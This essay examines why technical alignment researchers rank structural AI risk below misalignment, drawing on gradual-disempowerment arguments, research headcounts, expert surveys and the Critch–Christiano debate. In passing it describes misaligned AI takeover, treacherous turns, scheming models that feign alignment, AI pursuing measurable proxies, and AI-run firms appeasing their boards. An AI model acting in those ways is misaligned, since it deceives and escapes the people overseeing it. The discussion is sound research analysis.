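# Why technical alignment researchers often put structural AI risk second

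## What is structural AI risk, and what would count as a good reason to put it second?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of its technical work is called alignment, which is research on making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, similarly defines alignment as steering advanced systems to act as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviour. Researchers call the person or organisation whose intentions count the system's principal. The catastrophe that worries many of them most is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals seize control from humans.

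Structural AI risk arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions, and from how these in turn shape AI. It is harder to picture than other AI risks because it can do damage even when every system works properly and everyone involved means well. Few technical alignment researchers work on it. Some of the reasons they give are good, but who pays for research and what newcomers learn first also help explain why. Separating the good reasons from the other explanations requires a fairly exact definition of the risk and a standard for what counts as a good reason.

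### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that analysts were sorting the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. In misuse, a person does something unethical with a system that works as intended, such as sending phishing messages with a faked voice or video. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a single agent. If the engineer had been more careful, or if the criminal had not got hold of the tool, the harm would probably not have happened.

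For many harms, the behavior of a single agent is the wrong place to look. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that the level of risk often stays about the same when one agent behaves differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask how the slope got so steep than which skier set it off. A later explainer, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, gives the everyday example of burning fossil fuels. The cars run as designed and the drivers mean no harm, but the climate still warms, and one driver who gives up her car makes almost no difference.

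The structural view covers two directions of influence. The first is that AI can change the situation in which people act. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If better data processing let one state track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. A war that began this way might involve no AI system at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the scenario as illustrative and leave open how plausible it is. They are similarly careful about their historical parallel, a theory historians still dispute, that tightly interlocked railway timetables helped to push Europe into the First World War by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

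The situation can also affect the AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the pressure to cut that corner would have remained. Such pressure is harder to relieve between states, because no authority stands above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage in speed. This is a coordination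 problem, in which parties acting in their own interests together produce a result that all of them would rather avoid.

The Uber crash was an accident as well as an example of structural risk, so these categories don't separate risks well. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk. Whether risks should be sorted into accidents and misuse at all is also disputed. If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with another intervention. That comparison is the useful one for a researcher deciding what to work on next.

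Later classifications have mostly gone back to treating structural risk as a category rather than a perspective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the field into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and warns that the three overlap. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses four areas. Misuse has the same meaning as before. Misalignment is when the system knowingly, in a very broad sense of the word, causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system did not foresee. Structural risks are harms from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems, which nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

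That last definition keeps the counterfactual from 2019 and adds alignment to it, so structural risk is by definition the part of AI risk that aligning a single system does not fix. The definition leaves open whether any of that risk is catastrophic. A researcher can accept it and still believe that the leftover harms are bearable, or that people with well-aligned AI systems would deal with them.

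### The gradual disempowerment argument

The most developed argument that something catastrophic does fall there is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any coordinated seizure of power.

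Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, and that this has been stable only because those systems depend on people. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly by being needed. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a motive to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them.

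AI then removes the need for people by becoming more competitive than humans in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. This requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor a conspiracy among AI systems. Managers and officials feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who hesitate are eventually displaced by competitors who do not. Once people are no longer necessary, the growth of a firm or a state no longer depends on whether they flourish. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but these choices have much less influence.

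Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area, they become less able to protect themselves in others, which makes further losses more likely. Voters could try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on swaying public opinion, and their success brings them more wealth. A state with powerful AI can also shape what its citizens read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. They conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could even end in extinction, since keeping humans alive and well takes a lot of resources that companies and states would no longer have a reason to spend. They also conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent this.

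A hypothetical example shows how the steps might connect. A haulage company gives its dispatchers an AI system that proposes routes and prices. The dispatchers who approve proposals fastest earn the company the most, so they come to approve them with barely a look. A rival then replaces its dispatchers entirely and undercuts everyone, and the other companies do the same or close. The same happens in accounting and insurance. After some years the treasury collects far more from taxes on the profits of automated firms than from taxes on wages. The finance minister now meets with any of those firms that threatens to move abroad, while former dispatchers can't put pressure on the government by striking because they have no work to withhold. They can still vote, and they start a party to limit automation, but they follow politics through news feeds and assistants run by the same firms. The ministry's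 own AI system correctly forecasts that a limit would send the revenue to the country next door. The government postpones the limit, and a year later it depends on that revenue even more.

Civilisation could drift out of human control in this way even if AI systems faithfully follow the goals of the people who operate them, as David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview recorded in August 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) supports the early stage of this process, predicting that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency while their output moves away from what unaided humans would have valued, the drift out of human control begins while people are still nominally doing the work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the whole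 process as a build-up of local delegations, many of them rational for the person who makes them.

The treasury's part in the story has a precedent of sorts in rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and so have less reason to attend to their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares these states with one that lives on taxes from AI. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia. But the actual Saudi case fits the argument better. The state has spent oil money generously on its citizens while giving them very little say, and disempowerment is a loss of influence, which people can suffer while remaining comfortable for quite a while.

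The argument's reach depends heavily on the word "only" in its first claim. If governments also serve people out of law, habit or conviction, the end of economic need would weaken the tie between them but not break it. Critics add that the owners of aligned AI systems would see trouble coming and protect themselves, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Some of these critics instead expect power concentration, where a small group of humans ends up controlling nearly everything. In the haulage story, that group would be the owners of the automated firms, who could worry even someone who thinks gradual disempowerment far-fetched.

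### Denying the risk, ranking it lower, leaving it to others

An alignment researcher may not work on structural AI risk because she does not believe in it, but there are other possible reasons.

Outright denial of structural risk is rare and usually conditional. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubts that such disempowerment is plausible if researchers can align individual systems with their designers' intentions at little extra cost. The commenter still worries about humans using AI to grab power.

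Researchers can rank the risk lower and still take it seriously, as Duvenaud does. Asked to compare gradual disempowerment, his own topic, with the risk of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, he said that work on the treacherous turn was still under-funded and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He was judging how ready the work is, which leaves open which danger is greater. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, ranks by plausibility. He finds one version of the threat distinct and worth some consideration, but he is not convinced by it. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread ranked the risks the other way, giving about 40% to something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration, against 20% for AI systems that scheme their way to a takeover, or 10% after countermeasures.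 These are one person's guesses, and the 40% covers two outcomes that call for different remedies.

In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope and leave them to others. They call these risks "a much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach, and say they are much harder for an AI developer to address because they often call for new norms or institutions. They add that technical work still helps, since methods for aligning a model to an arbitrary target give regulators a tool. Allan Dafoe, a co-author, had argued for the structural perspective six years earlier, so ignorance of the idea cannot explain the decision, though his involvement does not prove that the division of labour is wise.

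The distinction matters because evidence that ought to change the mind of one of these people may not change another's. Strong new evidence that a structural catastrophe is likely would refute someone who denies the risk. Someone who ranks the problem lower because nobody knows how to make progress on it could accept that evidence without changing her ranking. Someone who leaves the problem to others would want to know whether those others are doing the work and can manage without her.

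### Reasons, causes and three tests

A reason is an argument for a choice, while a cause is whatever in fact produced it. A researcher may study the inner workings of neural networks because her doctoral supervisor did. Years later she may give an excellent argument for the subject, and it is no weaker for having played no part in her choice. A good argument may also be available to everyone and have influenced nobody's choice. The Uber engineers could have truthfully given the reason that a car that brakes at shadows is a bad car. The chief executive's impatience would still have been a cause, and anyone who wanted to prevent the next crash would have needed to know about it.

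People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence of what caused their choices, so it helps to examine the reasons themselves. A principled reason, as opposed to a convenient one, should pass three tests.

A good reason to put structural risk second should rest on a premise that someone could check. One such premise is that shareholders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were losing control of their company while they could still act. Evidence could count for or against this, even if there is little of it today. Simply saying "structural problems are less important" gives a critic no specific claim to test.

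A researcher with a good reason to put structural risk second should apply that reason evenly to other work. If she avoids structural risk because the scenarios are speculative, the same objection should bother her about her own field, since nobody has observed a misaligned takeover either. Shah and colleagues avoid this inconsistency. They accept that preparation for severe harm has to begin before clear evidence arrives, and they defer other matters besides structural risk, including goal drift and the novel dangers of superintelligence.

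**Would someone who gives this reason change course if its premise turned out to be false?** Someone who avoids structural risk because it has too few projects ready to start should move toward working on it as the field matures. This is the hardest test for outsiders to apply, because few people write down in advance what would change their minds. The best available evidence is whether they changed course when circumstances changed.

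A researcher can pass all three tests, by relying on a checkable premise, applying it fairly, and being ready to drop it, and still be wrong. Failing them does not show that the choice was bad, because someone who came to alignment research by habit may still do the most good there.

Google DeepMind's reason, that structural risks are harder for a developer to address, can be checked by looking for cases in which a developer's technical work changed the incentives of others, or failed to. It is less clear that the reason is applied evenly. The same paper keeps misuse in scope, and its plan for misuse includes strengthening society's defences, for example with AI that helps to patch critical infrastructure quickly. A developer cannot do that alone either. Google DeepMind could reply that a software patch is a much more definite thing to build than a new institution. That reply has some force,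 but it changes the question from who should do the work to how well anyone can do it. Research papers seldom meet the third test, which is to state what would bring an excluded topic back into scope.

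## How much structural work do alignment researchers do, and how important do they say it is?

Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that they were leaving structural risk to others. Few researchers publish such a statement, so the practical way to learn what the rest have left aside is to look at what they work on. Nobody seems to have counted structural work directly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of a yearly list from Arb Research, a small research consultancy, is the closest thing to a census of technical safety research.

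### Counting the people

The 2025 edition covers work published from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. The reviewers collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and a year of posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the field debates. Language models helped filter more than 3,000 candidate links. People then reviewed the remaining links by hand, kept about 800 and sorted them into some 70 research agendas, or clusters of work with similar methods, aims or leaders. According to the review's *Methodology* page, ten friends in AI safety read the draft, and the reviewers asked fifty technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

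The word "shallow" is fair, since the reviewers say they specialize in almost none of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. For most agendas they also estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. They explain in detail how they gathered papers but not how they arrived at these staff numbers, many of which are wide ranges such as "10 to 100". The estimates are precise enough to distinguish ten people from five hundred, but not much more precise than that.

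The 2025 edition has a new section, "Multi-agent first", which covers six agendas whose researchers start from several AI systems or from the society around them. Much of this is multi-agent safety, which is research on risks that arise when AI systems interact.

| Agenda | What its researchers work on | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to the role of participant or adviser in good human practices | 5 |
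| Aligning to the social contract | Deriving an AI system's rules from principles that citizens could agree on | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Using game theory to predict how groups of AI agents behave | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Testing and auditing settings with many agents | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Making AI answer to many different values and communities | 5–15 |
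| Aligning what? | Treating institutions, economies and cultures that use AI as things to align | 5–10 |
| All six | | 40–65 |

Even 40 to 65 may be too many, because Arb Research lists many of the same names under more than one agenda. All ten people and organisations named under "Aligning what?" also appear under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs", as do seven of the nine named under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs". Andrew Critch and Vincent Conitzer, who study how agents interact, each appear three times. Unless the reviewers divided each person's time between entries, the sum counts some people two or three times.

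By comparison, Arb Research counts more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", working on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. It counts another 100 or more on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Together, these two agendas have at least nine to fifteen FTEs for each one in the multi-agent section.

The 500 exaggerates the contrast, though. Iterative alignment teams turn a raw model into a usable product, and companies would pay for much of that work even if nobody there worried about an AI takeover. The gap remains without them. Eleven of the review's agendas on evaluations, which cover subjects such as deception, weapons knowledge and self-replication, total about 340 FTEs if one takes the lowest estimate for each. The lowest estimate for the multi-agent section is 40. Evaluations therefore have roughly eight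 times as many people, though evaluators also appear under more than one heading.

Several agendas aimed squarely at misaligned superintelligence also have few researchers, fewer than any of the multi-agent agendas. Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 FTEs work on how an AI system could rewrite itself without changing its goals, and 3 on a mathematical theory of aligned agents. It estimates that 30 to 60 work on tests for scheming, where a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other goal. That is about as many people as in the whole multi-agent section. Researchers seem to favor topics where they can run experiments on existing models, which leaves fewer people for both structural work and abstract theory.

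### What the count misses

Arb Research deliberately leaves misuse, policy, strategy, resilience and "indirect risk" out of its count. The count therefore excludes, for example, a think-tank analyst who studies how to slow a race between AI companies, though she is doing structural work. The figure shows roughly how much structural work technical researchers do, which is the question here, but not how much people do in AI safety as a whole. Critics who cite it as the size of the entire effort are misreading it.

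Some technical work is missing too. An economist who models how shrinking wages affect a state's tax revenue has no reason to put "AI alignment" in her abstract, so the search would miss her paper unless she was already on the list of 120 researchers. The reviewers also concede that, although they try to include early and unclear work, they mostly end up with "legible work on legible problems", where a legible problem is one that someone can already write a paper on.

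Publication counts probably understate structural research more than most other work. A researcher who builds a test for deceptive models can publish within months, while one who spends the year working out how to ask a testable question about institutional drift may have only a few private documents to show for it. Nobody knows how many people are doing this kind of work. I would guess too few to change the overall estimate, but that guess is based on little more than the small number of people who publish on the subject.

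Multi-agent work is also a poor proxy for structural work. A researcher can do much of the work in "Aligning to context" with one assistant and one user, because it is mainly about what human values are. The reviewers filed *Gradual Disempowerment* under "Aligned to who?", next to projects on democratic input into AI, although Kulveit and his co-authors worry about people losing influence whoever the AI is aligned to. Only "Aligning what?", which has 5 to 10 FTEs, closely matches the definition of structural risk, because its researchers study institutions and markets themselves.

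The proxy can also undercount structural work, because structural questions can turn up in ordinary alignment research without anybody labelling them as such. For example, a paper on how language models become less aligned as they compete for audiences is about market pressure on AI. The reviewers list it under theory for multiple AIs, but also under "emergent misalignment", an agenda about the side effects of narrow training. A strict count of structural work within technical safety research would come to perhaps ten people, and a generous one to about sixty-five.

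### What researchers said in 2020 and 2025

A small headcount would be unsurprising if researchers thought structural risk unimportant. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent, and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

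Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many systems that accidentally learned to seek influence in training eventually fail together. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and the clearest structural case, a war between humans that would not have become catastrophic without AI.

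The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for every scenario except "other scenarios", which got 20%. The median respondent put 50% in total on the three scenarios with misaligned AI. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that the scenario with a single hostile system had nevertheless received far more scrutiny than the rest. Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for it since entering the field. So by 2020 there was already a mismatch between what researchers thought likely and what they studied.

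Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The respondents included governance researchers, so these are not purely the views of technical alignment researchers.

A reader of the survey used its probabilities to estimate that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hard version of alignment, before considering how tractable or neglected each is. Clarke doubted that the numbers could support this, because the scenarios overlap and one field of research can affect several of them. Certain kinds of better cooperation, for example, would make both a war and a misalignment catastrophe less likely. His objection undermines any precise quota for structural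 research, but it also means that structural work could be worth doing even for someone who worries only about misaligned AI.

Five years later O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research directly. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents rated an area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The researchers running the survey multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score.

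Every area in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30. Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems came 7th, multi-agent security 8th, and the safety of multi-agent interactions 11th. Security and interaction safety both averaged 4.57 for importance, about the same as the areas at the very top of the list.

However, only six or seven people rated each of these areas. Respondents chose the categories in which they had expertise, so those rating multi-agent research mostly knew the field, and because the answers were anonymous, it is impossible to check whether they favoured their own subjects. The rest of the ranking has the same weakness. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, has only three ratings for importance.

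Mechanism design ranked lower. It is the study of how to write rules so that self-interested parties produce a good result, which makes it about the nearest thing to a technical tool for coordination problems. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, "peer incentivisation and automated mechanism design" came 56th and "mechanism design and multi-agent communication" came 64th. Their average importance scores were 3.0, from four raters, and 2.8, from five. These few experts gave much higher scores to measuring what groups of agents do than to redesigning the incentives the agents face.

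O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and sociotechnical research out of their list, so a structural topic could be included only if it looked like engineering. One such topic was "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI". Too few people rated it for it to be ranked, and the same was true of every other area in the accountability category and all those in fairness, privacy and ethics. The invitations had been roughly balanced across categories, and the organisers sent 45 more for the underrepresented ones. Among the respondents who described their background, 84% came from machine learning or computer science and 7% from policy or governance. The lack of ratings suggests that few technical researchers feel qualified to judge power concentration, though it doesn't show that they think it unimportant.

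Experts from a wider range of fields rank structural risks near the top. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 people, including academics, policymakers, staff of government safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and can revise its answers after seeing the group's. The panel judged 24 risks for 2025 to 2030. Two structural risks, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, were among the five with the most severe expected harm. The other three were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information.

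The panel also considered a future in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. It still gave power centralisation more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and did the same for inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics no longer exceeded 10%, so the panel apparently thought these efforts would reduce that risk. One expert called the concentration of power "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone", which an alignment researcher could cite as a reason to leave the problem to others.

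The threshold for "catastrophic" is fairly low here, since more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms would qualify. Alignment researchers usually have extinction or permanent loss of control in mind. The five-year window, however, leaves out most of a slow process such as gradual disempowerment. A high place on MIT's list therefore does not show that structural risk is a likely route to extinction, which the list was not designed to measure.

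### What the field's leaders said in 2026

The people who direct money and careers in AI safety now say they want the balance to change. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leading figures in existential risk work, surveyed attendees before the event. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

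The respondents' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers asked whether the community that works on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources, "on the current margin", to various risks, and scored the answers from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest at +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more or much more. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

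The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth out of fourteen, and 15% chose it.

Attendees also wrote memos for one another, and those calling for more emphasis on risks from aligned AI, such as power concentration, received many upvotes. The organisers reported broad consensus that these risks could be as important as alignment and deserved much more attention than they were getting.

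Critics soon attacked the survey in the comments on the published results. One objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared the same beliefs, then presented the poll as agreement among the leaders of the field. He said the organisers had also given participants a reading list with memos by prominent members of the same circle, some of which promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. He guessed that this circle represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject.

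An organiser conceded that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than that. The organisers had soon started ordering the memos by attendees' votes, and some of the memos they had highlighted at first did worse than others. He also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though he did not have full data.

Another commenter named camps that he thought the circle did not describe well, including academic machine learning, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and a loosely defined group concerned with multi-agent and sociopolitical safety. He placed himself and the first critic in that last group. An attendee replied that about half of the listed camps had been decently represented.

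The two complaints imply opposite biases. If the reading list swayed people, the score for human takeover is too high. If the summit had too few researchers from the multi-agent and sociopolitical camp, who are the most likely to argue for structural work, the results understate support for it. The published answers don't show which effect was larger.

The question about resources was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk meant less for another. One wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, so someone can believe that misaligned takeover is the greatest danger and still want the next researcher to work on something else.

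The vote on human takeover is also not necessarily a vote for work on structural risk in general. A general who uses obedient AI to stage a coup is misusing it, and the remedy might be a safeguard that makes the model refuse. If three firms come to dominate a market because each customer picks the best product, the problem is structural, and no refusal would help. Both concentrate power. The survey's example of a permanent authoritarian state could come about either way, and most of the 43 people who wanted more work on it may have had coups in mind.

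### How wide the gap is

Respondents to the 2020 survey gave the war scenario a median of 10% to 12.5% and the three misalignment scenarios 50% between them, a ratio of between 1:4 and 1:5. If effort followed probability alone, the ratio of researchers would be roughly similar. The generous count of structural work, compared with iterative alignment and capability evaluations, gives a ratio of between 1:9 and 1:15. The strict count of 5 to 10 people gives 1:60 or lower.

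These figures are unreliable because they combine opinions from 2020 with headcounts from 2025, use one war scenario to represent all structural risk, and assume that research fields match scenarios, which Clarke warns they do not. Effort also should not depend on probability alone, since a likely disaster that nobody knows how to prevent may deserve fewer people than a less likely one with an obvious remedy. But even if the ratio is wrong by a factor of three, structural risk still gets much less technical work, by the strict count, than its estimated share of the danger would suggest.

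Multi-agent safety provides the best evidence of a gap between how important researchers say structural work is and how much of it they do. Technical experts rated it highly for both importance and tractability and thought that $10 million would make a visible difference, yet Arb Research found only 10 to 15 FTEs working on the tools for it. The tractability rating makes it hard to defend the usual excuse that nobody knows what to do. However, these ratings come from six or seven people who had chosen the subject.

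The people who say that power concentration and the slow decay of institutions matter more are often not alignment researchers. They are summit attendees, many of whom run organisations, and panels of experts from other fields. Their preferred remedies are advocacy, policy and international relations, which Arb Research excluded from its count. An alignment researcher may agree with them and still conclude that other people should do this work. The surveys therefore don't show that technical researchers say one thing and do another, and none of the organisers published a comparison of respondents' answers with what those respondents worked on.

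One result from the summit suggests that short timelines may lead some people to put alignment first. The slight preference for less work on misaligned takeover came almost entirely from attendees who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may well accept that structural risk is serious and still believe that alignment has to come first.

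## Does alignment have to be solved first?

Many researchers who put alignment ahead of structural risk have an argument about order in mind. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a superhuman AI system is misaligned, it may take control from humans, and then progress on every other problem will have been wasted.
2. If superhuman AI systems are aligned, people can use them to solve the problems that remain.
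3. Superhuman AI may arrive within years, and there are too few researchers to prepare for everything.
4. So anyone who can work on alignment should do that first.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more modest version of the argument in a comment on Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He argued that AI systems may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people, and that this would be less likely if developers could better control what their systems try to do. That is a good reason to work on alignment, but showing that alignment comes before anything else requires the numbered premises.

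### Other catastrophes are permanent too

The first premise is hard to dispute, since research on how governments should tax automated firms would be useless after an AI takeover. But any permanent catastrophe has the same effect. If two nuclear states stumble into a war that kills everyone, alignment research will have been wasted too. Deciding which risk to work on first therefore requires knowing which catastrophe is more likely, which would happen sooner, and which can be prevented.

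Researchers disagree about how likely each kind of catastrophe is. In 2021 Critch gave at least a 10% chance to a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humans die out. He gave at most about a 3% chance to a single takeover of the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate. By contrast, in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median respondent assigned half the probability of an AI catastrophe to scenarios with misaligned AI.

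These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Two of the survey's three misalignment scenarios involve many AI systems or a slow loss of influence, and Critch might have counted some of those cases as part of his race to the bottom. Someone who thinks a sudden takeover is by far the most likely catastrophe can put alignment first for that reason alone, but everyone else needs the second premise.

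### Leaving the rest to aligned AI

Christiano described two ways aligned AI might help with society's remaining problems without much new invention. The techniques that align an AI system with one person could also align it with an organisation, so firms and governments could use AI within existing legal and social arrangements. AI systems could also represent individual people in markets and democracies. A participant in a later discussion suggested that people could ask an aligned AI to work out how AI systems should cooperate.

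This reply rests on a real difference between the two problems. People can delegate institutional reform to an AI system they trust, but someone must first do enough alignment work to justify that trust, and they can't safely delegate that work to a system whose alignment is in doubt. A researcher can therefore expect AI to fix institutions and still decline to leave alignment to it without being inconsistent.

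Many alignment researchers say more bluntly that either future aligned AIs will solve the structural problems or we are doomed anyway. Jan Kulveit, who works on gradual disempowerment, answers that the AI will serve whatever company or state built it. So the question of whom an aligned AI serves comes before the question of what it could solve.

In the haulage example from the first section, even if every AI system is perfectly aligned, the companies' systems serve the companies and the finance ministry's serves the ministry. The former dispatchers have whatever assistant they can afford, and its job-search advice is excellent, but the work they are looking for no longer exists. One of these systems could probably design a better arrangement, but somebody with the power to adopt it would first have to ask for one.

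The second premise is ambiguous. "People can use them" is true of some people, but the argument needs people with both a motive to fix the structural problem and enough influence to do so. The alternative of certain doom also leaves out the cases in between, where aligned AI might serve only a few owners, or might become useful only after those owners have stopped needing anyone else. Work done earlier could change who the principals are, even if it solved nothing else.

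Kulveit's objection, however, is stronger against the hope that aligned AI will preserve ordinary people's influence than against the hope that it will prevent extinction. Even a selfish head of state does not want to die, and an honest AI adviser would tell him if his policies were about to kill everyone. The distinction between these two outcomes recurs throughout the longest public argument on the subject.

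### Critch and Christiano

In November 2020 Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He had recently written *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) with David Krueger, a report relating twenty-nine research directions to existential risk. In the post Christiano commented on, Critch rated ten existing fields by how much a contribution to each would help humanity survive AI. He said around half his motivation was a concern that alignment, which usually deals with one person and one AI system, was not enough.

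Critch called the ratings entirely subjective. Preference learning, in which a system infers what a person wants, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, got 8, although he classed it as a field for one person and one system. Fields involving many agents could also score low. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, got 2 because he expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast machines. He also worried that machines that cooperate well might do so at the expense of humans.

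Critch thought technical researchers could help most by preparing for what he called governance demands, such as a public demand that AI be fair or that it not cause extinction. A company can dismiss a demand as impossible if the technique for meeting it is ten years away, but this is harder to do once researchers have published the technique. He also thought alignment researchers were treating society as a later step, just as researchers who made AI more capable had long treated safety.

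Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even with aligned AI. He asked which of them existing institutions with aligned AI would fail to handle, and how technical research would help. He thought improving institutions directly was among the most important things anyone could do, but that work would mostly not look like AI research, and he did not think computer scientists were the best people for it. He also denied putting all his hopes on alignment. He was trying to understand why Critch considered the alternatives so much more important, even before accounting for how neglected they were.

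Critch replied the next year that giving everyone a faithful AI system would amplify each person's agency without making society healthier, and might speed its destruction. He wanted systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. By then he thought existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and he adopted Dafoe's term "structural risk" for these problems.

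Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) supplies the concrete stories that his first post lacked. It describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single human or machine being the cause. An agent-agnostic process continues in much the same way whichever agents carry it out, as a war or an economy does. In one story, companies hand their management to AI systems and trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Eventually the web uses up things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

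Christiano did not see how this could happen if the systems were aligned. A company aligned with its shareholders would also automate and invest heavily, but it would eventually give them the proceeds. An aligned chief executive who saw disaster coming would meet with the board and explain it. Critch answered that the board would already have given up regular meetings because they slow the company down. It would have told the automated executive to act without them, even after the executive warned that its decisions would then fit the board's wishes less well. Each board would like the others to stop doing this, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

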